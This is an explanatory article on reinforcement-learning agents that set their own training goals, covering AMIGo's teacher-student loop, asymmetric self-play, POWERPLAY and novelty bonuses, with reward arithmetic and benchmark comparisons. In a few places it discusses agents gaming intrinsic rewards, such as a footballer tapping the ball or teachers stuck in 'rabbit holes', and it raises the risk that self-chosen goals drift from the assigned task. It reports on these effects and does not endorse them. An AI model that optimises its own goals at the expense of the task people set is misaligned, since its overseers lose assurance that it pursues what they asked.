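# Agents that generate their own goals: adversarial goal proposal as a method of exploration, and the risk of drift from the intended task

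## Why let an agent choose its own goals

Goal-generating agents are machine-learning systems that produce some of their own training goals instead of getting them all from a designer. In the adversarial version, a proposer generates goals and a solver tries to reach them. The proposer earns reward for goals that are hard for the solver but still achievable. Researchers built the first such systems to make agents explore environments that give little feedback. Since 2025 they have used the same method to train language models on problems the models write themselves. However, an agent that picks its own goals might neglect the task people gave it.

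### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment (in a maze, for example, the walls and its own position) and picks an action using its policy, a rule that turns states into actions. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. One run from a starting state to an end is an episode. The agent's return is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives the example of a discount factor of 0.99 per step, which makes a reward of 1 worth 0.86 to an agent that needs fifteen steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs seventeen, so the agent has a reason to reach it sooner. Training adjusts the policy so that actions that led to higher returns become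 more likely.

That adjustment only works if some returns are higher than others. Many tasks have sparse reward, meaning that the reward is zero for almost every state and action. An untrained agent acts more or less at random, and random action rarely gets far. Suppose a door opens only after one exact sequence of ten actions, with six actions available at each step. There are 6¹⁰ = 60,466,176 possible sequences, so each attempt has about one chance in 60 million. After a million attempts the agent still has less than a 2% chance of having seen a single reward. (The example is a bit unfair, since most tasks have more than one correct sequence. The exponential growth is real, though.)

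If the agent also gets a reward for completing the first five actions, and can practise the last five once it has mastered those, it should need roughly 15,500 attempts instead of 60 million, because each half has only 6⁵ = 7,776 possible sequences. Much of the research on exploration is about achieving reductions like this without a person having to mark the halfway point.

Language models also fail to learn from tasks that are hard enough, even though they do not start from random behaviour. A common training method samples a group of answers to one problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every answer scores zero, none is above average and the model does not change. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which a 14-billion-parameter model tried to repair real software bugs. Only about 5% of its attempts passed any test, and its average reward was about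 0.20 at step 16 and about 0.18 at step 146.

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied the extreme case, a puzzle that their small model never solved. The task was to find a path through a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes each. They tried plain reinforcement learning and three methods meant for such situations. Two of these give credit to individual reasoning steps, and the third encourages at least one correct answer among several. All of them scored zero. The step-by-step methods judge a step by how often attempts that continue from it succeed, so they have nothing to compare when every attempt fails. For one of these methods, the researchers brought in stronger models that could often finish the puzzle. This gave a signal at half or more of the steps, but the small model still did not learn.

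### Bonuses for novelty, and where they run out

Extrinsic reward is the reward for the task that designers want done, and intrinsic reward is reward the system gives itself. The agent normally maximises a weighted sum of the two, so adding intrinsic reward changes what it optimises. In Murphy's example, a football-playing agent that gets a bonus for touching the ball learns to tap it repeatedly instead of trying to win. A bonus of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) provably leaves the best policy unchanged, where γ is the discount factor, s and s′ are the states before and after the action, and Φ scores how promising a state is. Intrinsic rewards need not have this form, which makes the agent lose on leaving a promising state whatever it gained by entering.

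*Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) sorts intrinsic motivation into two families. Knowledge-based motivation rewards the agent for encountering something it did not know or expect, such as a new state or a failed prediction. Competence-based motivation rewards it for reaching goals it has set itself. Agents with competence-based motivation are called "autotelic", from the Greek for "self" and "goal".

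The simplest novelty bonus is 1/√N(s), where N(s) is the number of times the agent has visited state s. The bonus is 1 on the first visit, 1/2 on the fourth and 1/10 on the hundredth. This works as intended in a maze that never changes, because the bonus shrinks near the start and the agent moves outwards.

Novelty bonuses work poorly when every episode has a new layout, as in the procedurally generated environments that researchers use to stop agents memorising one map. An agent there may never see the same state twice. Raileanu and Rocktäschel (2020) point out in *RIDE* that it may count two states as different merely because the walls have a different texture. If nearly every state is new, the bonus is about the same everywhere and doesn't guide the agent.

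Counting something coarser, such as the agent's coordinates, has the opposite problem. Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu (2023), in *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs*, tested this in a set of rooms with lava for walls, where the agent earned reward only by reaching the exit. They compared a lifetime bonus, based on visit counts over all of training, with a per-episode bonus, whose counts reset at the start of each episode.

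| Number of different maps | Reward with lifetime bonus | Reward with per-episode bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| No map repeats | 0.00 | 0.87 |

With the lifetime bonus, an agent that has often visited the top-left corner of earlier maps has no reason to look there in a new one, even if the exit is now there.

The per-episode bonus does not work everywhere. On one fixed map full of dead-end corridors, it averaged 0.10, against 0.96 for the lifetime bonus, because each dead end earned the same bonus again in every episode. The lifetime bonus also recovered to 0.99 on the never-repeating lava maps when Henaff and colleagues counted the game's text messages instead of coordinates. So novelty can work across changing layouts if someone knows what to count, but that can be hard to know. *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic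 Bonuses* (2022) reports that a leading count-based method failed completely in one environment because each observation included a clock, which made every observation unique.

### Goals, and a loop that produces them

Competence-based methods need a goal-conditioned policy, which takes a goal as input as well as the state that an ordinary policy uses to choose an action. The same network can then act differently when the goal is "reach the north wall" and when it is "pick up the key". Each goal comes with a test of whether the agent has achieved it, and in the simplest case the reward is 1 if the state passes the test and 0 otherwise. An agent that has never solved the main task can still achieve some of these goals and learn from doing so.

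Someone or something has to choose the goals. In the proposer-solver loop, a second part of the system does it:

1. The proposer produces a goal.
2. The solver attempts it, using its goal-conditioned policy.
3. A verifier checks whether the solver reached it.
4. The solver earns reward for success. The proposer earns reward according to difficulty, with nothing to gain from goals that the solver always reaches or never reaches.
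5. Both update, and the loop repeats.

As the solver improves, hard goals become easy and stop earning the proposer a reward, so it has to propose harder ones. This creates a curriculum, an ordering of tasks from easy to hard, that no person wrote. In *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017) stress that this differs from a novelty bonus, because the proposer has reason to keep sending the solver to a state it has seen many times if it still has trouble getting there.

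None of this guarantees that the practice helps with the task people care about. Prakash and Buvanesh's model did learn the ten-branch puzzle once they mixed in an equal share of easier puzzles with five branches of five nodes, without changing the learning algorithm. Other easy puzzles didn't help. With two-branch puzzles in the mix, the model often checked two branches and then guessed. With paths only two nodes long, it looked up the answer in the list of connections and never learned to backtrack. In both cases the training reward stayed near 0.5, the score for solving only the easy half. Here people chose the easy puzzles and could see which ones worked. A proposer that uses only the solver's successes and failures may be unable to distinguish the useful easy puzzles from the useless ones.

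### Where the idea came from

Around 1990, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent whenever its internal model of the world made a wrong prediction. As the model learned, its errors would shrink and so would the reward, and the agent would become "bored" and explore elsewhere. In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, Schmidhuber (1991) pointed out that pure noise never becomes predictable, so such an agent would keep observing it indefinitely. He proposed rewarding improvement instead of error, by adding the change in the model's estimated reliability to any external reward. In a test world with 100 states, partly random and partly predictable, the model's error fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration. Researchers still work on this problem, now called the "noisy TV" after a screen of static that holds a curious agent's attention. *Beyond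 Noisy-TVs* (2025) again proposes monitoring learning progress.

These agents looked for surprising situations, which is not yet the same as posing themselves a task. Schmidhuber (2011), in *POWERPLAY*, took that further step. The framework searches for a pair, made up of a new task and a modification of the current solver, that meets three conditions:

- the old solver cannot do the new task;
- the modified solver can;
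- the modified solver can still do every earlier task.

It accepts the first pair that passes, which biases it towards simple tasks, and then starts again. Doing an old task with less time or memory also counts as a new task. Checking the third condition, that the solver can still solve every earlier task, can take much of the computation.

Schmidhuber left open when self-made tasks would speed up learning on tasks that people set, and called for theory and experiments to find out. He also warned that a general version of the system, running on a network with access to physical devices, would keep changing in ways that are hard to predict, and that its curiosity might occasionally conflict with human intentions.

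Baranes and Oudeyer (2013), in *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots*, applied self-set goals to robot control. A robot with many joints can produce the same effect in many ways, so one that explores by trying motor commands may learn ten ways to push a ball forward when learning to push it in ten directions would be more useful. Their system picks an effect as its goal, then searches for commands that achieve it. It favors goals in regions where its recent attempts have been improving, which is Schmidhuber's learning progress applied to skill instead of prediction. They tested it on a jointed arm, a four-legged walker and an arm holding a fishing rod. Exploring goals could be much faster than exploring commands, and choosing goals by progress worked better than choosing them at random. The robot also learned which effects it could not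 produce.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues name Baranes and Oudeyer's method as the closest earlier work to their own. The main difference is that the earlier method needs a goal space it can explicitly divide and sample from, while the later system has a learned proposer that sets goals through its own actions.

### Three things people mean by "setting its own goals"

A practice goal is one that an agent pursues in training because reaching it teaches the agent something. For example, a pianist might play a difficult passage at half speed to learn it, without planning to perform it that way. The proposer-solver loop produces practice goals, and *Learning with AMIGO* (Campero, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2020) compares them to the challenges children set themselves in play.

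A subgoal is a goal that an agent adopts as a step towards its assigned task, such as buying onions to make soup. *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a system in which a language model breaks an instruction into subtasks and an agent learns to carry them out. The agent mastered 12 subtasks with the language model's plans, compared with 14 in the same time with ideal plans. With poor plans, it failed to learn effectively.

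A final objective is what an agent pursues for its own sake. Suppose a woman takes up running because her doctor wants her to lower her blood pressure, and two years later she is running on a stress fracture to beat her personal best. Her final objective has changed from health to a faster time.

Evidence about one of these is not necessarily evidence about another. A proposer that fills training with bizarre goals gives the solver bad practice material, but the solver may still do its assigned task after training, when the proposer is no longer running. An agent that chooses a foolish subgoal is still trying to do what people asked, but doing it badly. Neither case shows that the final objective has changed.

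Reward during practice shapes the policy, so habits can carry over to the assigned task. The footballer that learned to tap the ball may well do the same in a match. Researchers can test whether this happens in a given system by removing the practice reward, assigning the task and watching what the agent does. A leftover habit that fades with further training would be weak evidence of a new objective. It would be much stronger evidence if the agent kept giving up reward on its assigned task to reach its old practice goals.

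## How AMIGo's teacher and student train each other

Campero and colleagues presented AMIGo (Adversarially Motivated Intrinsic Goals) at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2021. It is a simple version of the proposer-solver loop, with the proposer called the teacher and the solver called the student. The teacher picks a square on a map, and the student tries to change what is on it. The teacher earns reward if the student succeeds without doing so too quickly.

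AMIGo was tested in MiniGrid, a collection of small puzzles that researchers often use to compare exploration methods. Each puzzle is a grid of tiles, and a tile can hold one object, such as a wall, a door, a key, a ball or a box. The layout is new in every episode. The agent can turn, move forward, pick something up, drop it, or "toggle" an object, which opens doors and boxes. It gets extrinsic reward only for reaching a particular object, for example a ball in a locked room.

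### One training cycle

At the start of an episode, the teacher receives the whole map, with three numbers for each tile that encode the kind of object, its colour, and its state (such as whether a door is open or closed). The teacher's network assigns each tile a probability, and the system draws one tile at random according to those probabilities and uses its coordinates as the goal.

The student receives the same map with an extra layer that marks the goal tile. It then acts until it reaches the goal or the episode ends. The verifier compares the goal tile with what was there when the episode began, and any difference counts as success. So the student can succeed by walking onto the tile if it is empty, taking a key from it, opening a door there, or dropping an object on it. After a success, the teacher proposes another goal.

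Even a simple goal like reaching a coordinate can take a lot of work. If the tile is in the corner of a locked room, the student has to find the right key, carry it to the door, unlock the door and walk in.

For reaching a goal in t steps, the student earns

1 − 0.9 × t / t_max

where t_max is the longest an episode can last. It earns 0 if it fails. With a limit of 100 steps, a goal reached in 10 steps is worth 0.91 and a goal reached in 90 steps is worth 0.19. MiniGrid uses the same formula for the extrinsic reward, and the student's total reward is the sum of the two.

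The teacher's reward depends on a threshold, t*:

- +α if the student reached the goal in t* steps or more;
- −β if the student reached it in fewer steps, or never.

Campero and colleagues tried several values and got the best results with α = 0.7 and β = 0.3. They also raised the threshold, t*, by one whenever the student reached goals in more than t* steps ten times in a row. In their first experiments, a fixed threshold had also led to harder goals, but it had to be chosen carefully for each environment. Mu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions*, re-ran AMIGo with what they describe as its original settings, which start t* at 7 and cap it at 100.

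Suppose t* is 5 and an episode lasts at most 100 steps:

| What the student does | Student's reward | Teacher's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in 3 steps | 0.973 | −0.3 |
| Reaches the goal in 8 steps | 0.928 | +0.7 |
| Never reaches the goal | 0 | −0.3 |

The eight-step success also counts towards the ten successes in a row that raise t*. Once t* has climbed to 9, the teacher loses 0.3 for a goal the student reaches in eight steps. It also loses 0.3 if t* is still 5 but the student finds a four-step route. In both cases, the teacher has to propose a different goal to keep earning reward.

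### Slow, reliable successes pay best

Let p be the probability that the student reaches a goal slowly, meaning in at least t* steps. With probability 1 − p it either reaches the goal too quickly or fails. The teacher's expected reward is

0.7p − 0.3(1 − p) = p − 0.3

In AMIGo, the teacher earns an average reward of 0.2 for a goal that the student reaches slowly half the time and otherwise fails to reach. It earns the maximum, 0.7, for a goal that the student always reaches slowly, and it breaks even if the student reaches the goal slowly 30% of the time and otherwise fails. A good goal therefore takes many steps, but the student does not usually fail to reach it.

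The formula also shows a weakness in the reward, since p is 0 both for a tile right next to the student and for one the student can't reach. The teacher loses 0.3 in either case, and the penalty doesn't indicate whether the next goal should be harder or easier. The teacher can learn this only by proposing other tiles. Campero and colleagues therefore add a term to the training that favours spreading the probabilities over many tiles, which helps stop the teacher from settling on a poor choice early.

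"Learning with AMIGo: Adversarially Motivated Intrinsic Goals" calls the arrangement "constructively adversarial". It is adversarial because the student earns more for reaching a goal quickly, while the teacher earns reward only when the student is slow. A teacher rewarded only for the student's failures could keep proposing impossible goals, from which the student would learn nothing. AMIGo's teacher loses reward for impossible goals, so the two networks' rewards partly align, and both earn reward in the eight-step example.

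The teacher has two further sources of reward, and neither depends on t*. The first is a bonus for choosing a tile where the type of object changes from one episode to the next, such as a door that becomes a wall. The teacher receives this bonus whether or not the student caused the change, which steers it towards the parts of the map that vary. Campero and colleagues say that the bonus may not suit every domain and is not essential to AMIGo.

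Second, the teacher also receives the extrinsic reward when the student solves the puzzle, even if the goal it proposed was somewhere else. Once the student is good at fetching the ball, that goal is too easy, and the teacher loses 0.3 reward for proposing it. From this penalty alone, the teacher would learn to send the student away from the task the designers wanted done. Sharing the extrinsic reward counteracts this.

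### Five phases of training

Campero and colleagues describe how the rewards and the threshold changed during one run on OMhard, one of their hardest tasks. They divide the run into five phases:

1. The student slowly learns to reach easy goals, and the teacher learns to propose tiles close to it. Both benefit.
2. The student now reaches those tiles too quickly. The teacher's reward drops, and it starts to propose harder goals.
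3. The two settle into a balance, with goals that are difficult enough to make the student improve.
4. The student becomes too good again, and the teacher has to raise the difficulty.
5. The goals become so hard that the student can't reach them, and it has to improve before it can earn reward from them.

The researchers added these phases afterwards to make the curves easier to read. The algorithm has no built-in phases, and another run might not divide as clearly.

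The teacher first proposed nearby tiles, then goals that required the student to cross rooms and open doors, and later goals that required it to move obstacles and handle objects. This progression often happened before the student had earned any extrinsic reward, so the loop can lead an agent to keys and doors before it has any evidence that they matter for the task. The bonus for tiles that vary between episodes probably contributed, since objects are often on those tiles.

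### Results on six tasks

The tests used two families of puzzles. In Key Corridor (KC), the agent must find a key in one room and use it to open another room that contains the ball. The three versions, KCmedium, KChard and KCharder, differ in size. Obstructed Maze (OM) also has locked doors. OMmedium has only one, with the key in plain view. In OMmedhard and OMhard, the agent must take the key out of a box and move a ball that blocks the door before unlocking it. OMhard allows longer episodes than OMmedhard.

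Campero and colleagues compared AMIGo with six other methods:

- IMPALA, the reinforcement-learning system on which they built AMIGo, with no intrinsic reward;
- Count, a bonus based on visit counts;
- RND (random network distillation), which trains one network to imitate another whose weights are random and fixed, and treats a state as new if the imitation is poor there;
- ICM (intrinsic curiosity module), a bonus for states that the agent's own model predicted badly;
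- RIDE, Raileanu and Rocktäschel's method, a bonus for actions that change the agent's internal representation of the state a lot;
- asymmetric self-play, in which the proposer must first do the task itself.

AMIGo saw the whole map, but some of the novelty methods were designed for agents that see only their surroundings. The researchers therefore ran Count, RND, ICM and RIDE in four modes, covering every combination of a full or partial view for the policy and for the part that computes the bonus. They reported each method's best mode on each task. This came to 114 experiments, each with five runs from different random seeds. The table gives the mean extrinsic reward at the end of training and, for the hard tasks, the standard deviation across runs.

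| Method | KCmedium | OMmedium | OMmedhard | KChard | KCharder | OMhard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMIGo | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.54 ± 0.45 | 0.44 ± 0.44 | 0.17 ± 0.34 |
| RND | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.23 ± 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| RIDE | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.19 ± 0.37 | 0 | 0 |
| Count | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ICM | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| IMPALA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Asymmetric self-play | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

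An agent cannot score 1, because every step lowers the reward. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) notes that MiniGrid's formula mixes whether the agent succeeds with how fast it is. In these tasks, a score of around 0.9 means the agent succeeds nearly every time and takes a fairly direct route.

On the three medium tasks, AMIGo did about as well as RND and RIDE. On the hard tasks it had higher mean scores, but the standard deviations are nearly as large as the means, or larger. Its mean score on OMhard was 0.17 because it learned the task in one run out of five and failed in the other four. One run at 0.85 and four at 0 give exactly a mean of 0.17 and a standard deviation of 0.34.

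By the same arithmetic, AMIGo's score on KChard fits three runs at about 0.9 and two at 0, while RIDE's fits one success in five runs. This is weak evidence that AMIGo is better, because if the two methods were equally good and four of their ten runs succeeded, AMIGo would get at least three of the four successes about a quarter of the time. The result on KCharder is stronger evidence, since AMIGo scored 0.44 and no other method scored above 0.

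The observation modes greatly affect the comparison. When the novelty methods saw the whole map in both parts, as AMIGo did, none of them scored above 0.04 on any task. Campero and colleagues attribute the low scores of Count and RND to a common problem with novelty bonuses, which is that when layouts change, almost every full map counts as new. RIDE has a related problem. One action usually changes only a single number in the full map, so every action looks about equally important. With a partial view, both RND and RIDE did well on all three medium tasks. This suggests that AMIGo's main advantage at the time was its ability to use a full map in worlds that never repeat.

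### How much the teacher depends on the task

Campero and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of AMIGo to see which ones mattered. The table shows how many million steps each version needed to reach its final score. A dash means the version never learned to get any extrinsic reward.

| Version | KCmedium | OMmedium | OMmedhard | KChard | KCharder | OMhard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AMIGo | 7 | 8 | 320 | 140 | 300 | 370 |
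| No extrinsic reward for the teacher | 240 | 50 | – | – | – | – |
| No bonus for tiles that vary | 400 | 37 | – | – | – | – |
| Extra bonus for novel goals | 15 | 20 | 350 | 100 | 370 | – |
| Gaussian teacher reward | 320 | 60 | – | – | – | – |
| Linear-exponential teacher reward | – | – | – | – | – | – |

Without the teacher's extrinsic reward, AMIGo could no longer learn any of the four harder tasks and needed about 34 times as many steps on KCmedium. Removing the bonus for tiles that vary had much the same effect, which seems to contradict the description of that bonus as inessential. The OMhard results deserve less weight than the others, because a version with a one-in-five chance of learning the task in each run would fail five times in a row about a third of the time.

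The first of these results needs explaining, because the extrinsic reward is zero until the student first solves the puzzle, and until then the teacher learns from the same signals in both versions. The difference must arise after the first lucky successes. In the full version, the teacher gets a reward for whatever goal it had proposed at the time, so it becomes more likely to propose similar goals, and the student may come near the ball more often. In the reduced version, a success has no effect on the teacher, which may keep sending the student elsewhere. Campero and colleagues don't test this explanation, but it fits their reason for including the reward.

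The last two rows replace the all-or-nothing threshold with smoother rewards. In the Gaussian version, the teacher earns the most when the student takes exactly t* steps, less the further the number of steps is from t* in either direction, and −1 if the student never reaches the goal. In the linear-exponential version, the reward for a goal reached in t steps is t/t* when t is below t* and decays exponentially above it. The researchers found that with smooth rewards the teacher often ended up in "rabbit holes", proposing goals that brought it some reward but didn't help the student with the task, even though these rewards tell the teacher how close it came to t*.

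For example, when t* = 5 and the student reaches a goal in four steps, the linear-exponential rule gives the teacher a reward of 0.8 out of a maximum of 1, while the original rule gives it −0.3. Under the smoother rule, the teacher could therefore receive high rewards for goals that are slightly too easy. Those goals never raise t*, because only successes that take more than t* steps count towards raising it.

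AMIGo sets its own goals only within limits that people designed. They chose the kind of goal (a change to one tile), the test for reaching it, the rule for difficulty and the bonus for tiles that vary. The teacher chooses which tile comes next. Campero and colleagues say that the method can supplement extrinsic reward or replace it where there is none. Their results on the harder tasks support only its use as a supplement, since the student still received extrinsic reward even in the version where the teacher did not.

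The failures also concern practice goals, not the agent's final objective, because the weaker versions never learned the harder tasks.

### What AMIGo needs

Campero and colleagues gave both networks a full view of the map because goals are coordinates on it. They list this as a constraint of their set-up, though not a fundamental one. Mu and colleagues later trained a student that saw only a 7 × 7 patch around itself, while the teacher still saw the whole map. This student learned all three Key Corridor tasks.

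Expressing goals as coordinates is a bigger restriction. It works in MiniGrid because nearly everything that matters there happens on a particular tile, but many other environments aren't like that. Mu and colleagues also tried AMIGo in MiniHack, a set of tasks based on the dungeon game NetHack. In one task, the agent has to find a magic wand, select it from its belongings and fire it at a minotaur. Selecting the wand doesn't correspond to any tile. AMIGo scored 1.00 on a medium version of this task and 0 on a hard version, while a variant that proposes goals in words scored 0.85 on the hard version.

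AMIGo also needed a lot of practice, between 140 and 370 million steps on the four harder tasks. That is practical in a simulator, where Mu and colleagues' longest runs took about 20 hours on a machine with one graphics processor, but a robot that takes one action per second would need nine and a half years for 300 million steps.

### Later results on the same tasks

AMIGo's lead over novelty bonuses was short. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *BeBold*, introduced a bonus for stepping from a familiar state s into an unfamiliar state s′:

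max(1/N(s′) − 1/N(s), 0)

N is the number of visits to a state over the whole of training. Moving from a state with 100 visits to one with 2 earns 0.49, and moving between two equally familiar states earns nothing. The agent gets this bonus only on its first visit to s′ in an episode, so it can't collect it repeatedly by walking back and forth. In practice, the method estimates N with RND.

BeBold solved 12 hard MiniGrid tasks, including KChard, KCharder and OMhard, within 120 million steps each and with no teacher. AMIGo scored 0 on KChard and KCharder in the same tests. Campero and colleagues report that it needs 140 million and 300 million steps on those tasks, respectively, but Zhang and colleagues stopped it at 120 million, so it had almost no chance of solving them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that AMIGo does better with 500 million steps. Their result shows that BeBold is faster,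 but it doesn't show that AMIGo can't learn the tasks.

They also object that AMIGo's student can always earn more reward from a new goal, so the policy it learns may not be the best one for the task. A count-based bonus, by contrast, eventually fades and leaves only the extrinsic reward. The objection is fair in principle, but the loss in performance seems small on tasks that AMIGo does learn. AMIGo scored 0.92 on KCharder in Mu and colleagues' tests, compared with BeBold's 0.94 in Zhang and colleagues' own tests.

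Mu and colleagues compared AMIGo with NovelD, the BeBold team's later version of its method. The scores below are interquartile means, which leave out the best and worst quarters of the results.

| Task | AMIGo | NovelD |
|---|---|---|
| KCmedium | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| KChard | 0.82 | 0.07 |
| KCharder | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| OMmedium | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| OMmedhard | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| OMhard | 0.17 | 0.91 |

AMIGo did far better than NovelD on the two harder Key Corridor tasks but far worse on OMhard. AMIGo averaged 0.62 over all six tasks and NovelD averaged 0.51, with overlapping confidence intervals.

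It is hard to know how much of this reflects the methods themselves. NovelD scored 0.00 on KCharder and BeBold scored 0.94, though the two use nearly the same bonus. AMIGo scored 0.18 on OMmedium here and 0.92 in the original paper. Scores for the simpler methods vary too. RIDE scored 0.19 on KChard in Campero and colleagues' tests and 0.93 in Zhang and colleagues', and IMPALA with no bonus has scored both 0 and 0.91 on KCmedium. If the higher RIDE score is right, AMIGo had no lead on KChard even in 2020. Settings and implementation clearly matter a great deal, and none of these teams was neutral. Zhang and colleagues were testing their own method, and three researchers worked on both AMIGo and Mu and colleagues' paper.

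Later novelty methods have reduced the number of training steps much further. *DEIR* (2023) needed about 70% as many steps as NovelD on ObstructedMaze-Full, the full maze of which OMhard is one quarter. In *Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) reward the agent for reaching states many steps away from everything it has already seen in the episode. Their agent came close to the best possible score on the full maze within 20 million steps, half as many as NovelD, whereas AMIGo had needed 370 million for one success on OMhard.

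In *Automated Rewards via LLM-Generated Progress Functions* (2024), a language model writes code that measures progress on the task, and NovelD uses those measurements to judge what is new. On OMmedhard, this method reached a reward of 0.75 after 16 million steps, compared with 40 million for NovelD with RND. AMIGo took 320 million steps to reach its final score there.

Researchers still use these puzzles. *CIG* (2026) includes OMmedhard as the hardest of its three basic MiniGrid tests, for agents that explore without ever receiving the extrinsic reward. In *Going Beyond State-Reaching* (Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris, 2026), the agent has to solve KCharder from images.

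That agent sets itself goals, but it has no adversarial teacher. It explores with a novelty bonus until it reaches an unusually new state, then works out which parts of the image made that state new. Those parts become a goal, which the agent practises reaching and later uses as a starting point for further exploration. On KCharder, both this agent and a cruder version that tried to reproduce the whole image outperformed an agent with only the novelty bonus. On the other two test environments, the cruder version did worse than the novelty-only agent.

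## Proposers that must first do the task themselves

AMIGo's teacher can pick a tile that the student cannot reach. AMIGo also requires people to decide in advance that a goal is a tile. Asymmetric self-play, which Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced in 2017, avoids both problems by making the proposer carry out each task before setting it. The state the proposer ends up in defines the task.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues call the proposer Alice and the solver Bob. Both control the same agent in the same environment, but they have separate policies and rewards.

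### One round of self-play

Alice starts in some state s₀ and acts until she chooses a special "stop" action. Bob then takes over, in one of two versions of the game:

- In the reverse version, Bob starts where Alice stopped and has to bring the environment back to s₀.
- In the repeat version, the environment resets to s₀ and Bob has to reach the state where Alice stopped.

For example, if Alice opens a door, Bob has to close it in the reverse version. In the repeat version, he finds it closed and has to open it. The reverse version needs an environment where actions can be undone, and the repeat version needs one that can be reset.

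These rounds give no extrinsic reward. Training mixes them with episodes of the target task, in which Bob acts alone and earns extrinsic reward. Bob's policy takes a goal as input, and this input is set to zero during the target task.

The rewards for a round of self-play are

R_B = −γt_B

R_A = γ · max(0, t_B − t_A)

where t_A is the number of steps Alice took before stopping and t_B is the number Bob needed. Here γ is not a discount factor but a constant that puts these rewards on a similar scale to the extrinsic reward. The whole round can last at most t_max steps. If Bob runs out of time, t_B counts as t_max − t_A, so Alice's reward for a failure is γ · max(0, t_max − 2t_A).

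With t_max = 30, this gives:

| Alice's steps | What Bob does | Alice's reward | Bob's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Fails | 20γ | −25γ |
| 10 | Fails | 10γ | −20γ |
| 15 | Fails | 0 | −15γ |
| 5 | Succeeds in 12 steps | 7γ | −12γ |
| 5 | Succeeds in 5 steps | 0 | −5γ |

Alice therefore does best by finding the simplest task that Bob can't do. Sukhbaatar and colleagues expect such a task to be just beyond his current abilities, which makes it easier for him to learn. AMIGo needs a threshold, and a rule for raising it, to get a similar effect.

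The formula also keeps Alice from earning a reward just by leaving Bob too few steps. If she takes 20 of the 30 steps, Bob has only 10 left and may well fail, but her reward is zero. She is rewarded for his failure only if he had more steps than she used, which in the repeat version means he could have succeeded by copying her.

### The equilibrium argument

Sukhbaatar and colleagues argue that, under ideal conditions, self-play would teach Bob the fastest way to get from any state to any other. The argument makes several assumptions:

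- There are finitely many states, and an action taken in a given state always has the same result.
- Each policy is a table. Bob's has a separate entry for every pair of current state and target state, so he can change how he does one task without affecting the others.
- The environment either resets or is perfectly reversible, so that undoing a task takes no longer than doing it.
- Starting states are random and cover the whole space.

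Now suppose that Alice and Bob have reached an equilibrium, meaning that neither could earn more by changing policy while the other's policy stayed the same. Call Bob's policy "fast" if it takes the fewest possible steps on every task. The argument that it must be fast goes as follows:

1. Suppose Alice earns a positive reward on some task. Then Bob takes longer over it than she did, so a quicker way exists and Bob could earn more by using it. That contradicts the equilibrium, so Alice must be earning zero.
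2. Suppose there is a task on which Bob is slower than he could be. If Alice sometimes proposed it, he could earn more by speeding up. That again contradicts the equilibrium, so she must never propose it.
3. But then Alice could start proposing it, taking the fastest route herself. Bob would take longer than she did, and she would earn more than zero. So she could improve too, which is another contradiction.
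4. No such task can exist, and Bob's policy is fast.

This argument describes an equilibrium but doesn't show that training would reach one. It also leaves out the time limit. With t_max = 30, Alice gets no reward for a task that takes at least 15 steps, even if Bob fails it, so step 3 of the argument doesn't hold for states that are far apart.

Step 3 also requires Alice to switch to a task that she has never proposed. Practical learning algorithms change a policy a little at a time, mostly by making actions that earned reward more likely. Sukhbaatar and colleagues acknowledge that, with such local changes, the argument covers only tasks that Alice already has some chance of proposing. They say there are no guarantees when neural networks replace tables. A change to a network's weights can alter its behaviour in many states at once, so Bob may get slower at one task while he learns another.

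Sukhbaatar and colleagues saw a version of this when they trained a simulated swimming worm. Alice tended to swim in one direction, so Bob mostly learned to move along that direction rather than between any two points. Alice had no incentive to vary her tasks, because she could earn as much reward by repeating one task that Bob found hard as by proposing many different ones. The researchers suggest using several Alices and training them to behave differently.

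Imperfect reversibility can cause the same problem. Suppose Alice can roll a ball down a hill in 3 steps, but the quickest way to bring it back takes 10. In the reverse version she earns 7γ every time, even after Bob has nothing left to learn about the task.

### The objection that Alice gets stuck

Held, Florensa and colleagues (2017) warned in *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents* that asymmetric self-play could bias exploration. Much the same group gave a detailed analysis in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (Florensa, Held and colleagues, 2017), where they wanted an agent to reach one fixed point in a maze from anywhere else in it. Alice started at that point, moved away and stopped, and Bob then had to get back. This worked better than starting Bob at random places, but progress stalled with at least 40% of the starting positions unsolved.

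One of the two reasons the paper gives is that Alice's movements were continuous and her policy was a Gaussian, a distribution with a single peak. Such a policy can't make both "left" and "right" likely while making everything in between unlikely, so she tended to settle on one direction.

The other is that Bob sometimes improved faster than Alice. If she takes 12 steps to reach a spot and he gets back in 8, her reward is max(0, 8 − 12) = 0. Once nearly everything she tries earns zero, she has almost no signal to learn from, which is the same sparse-reward problem that self-play was meant to solve.

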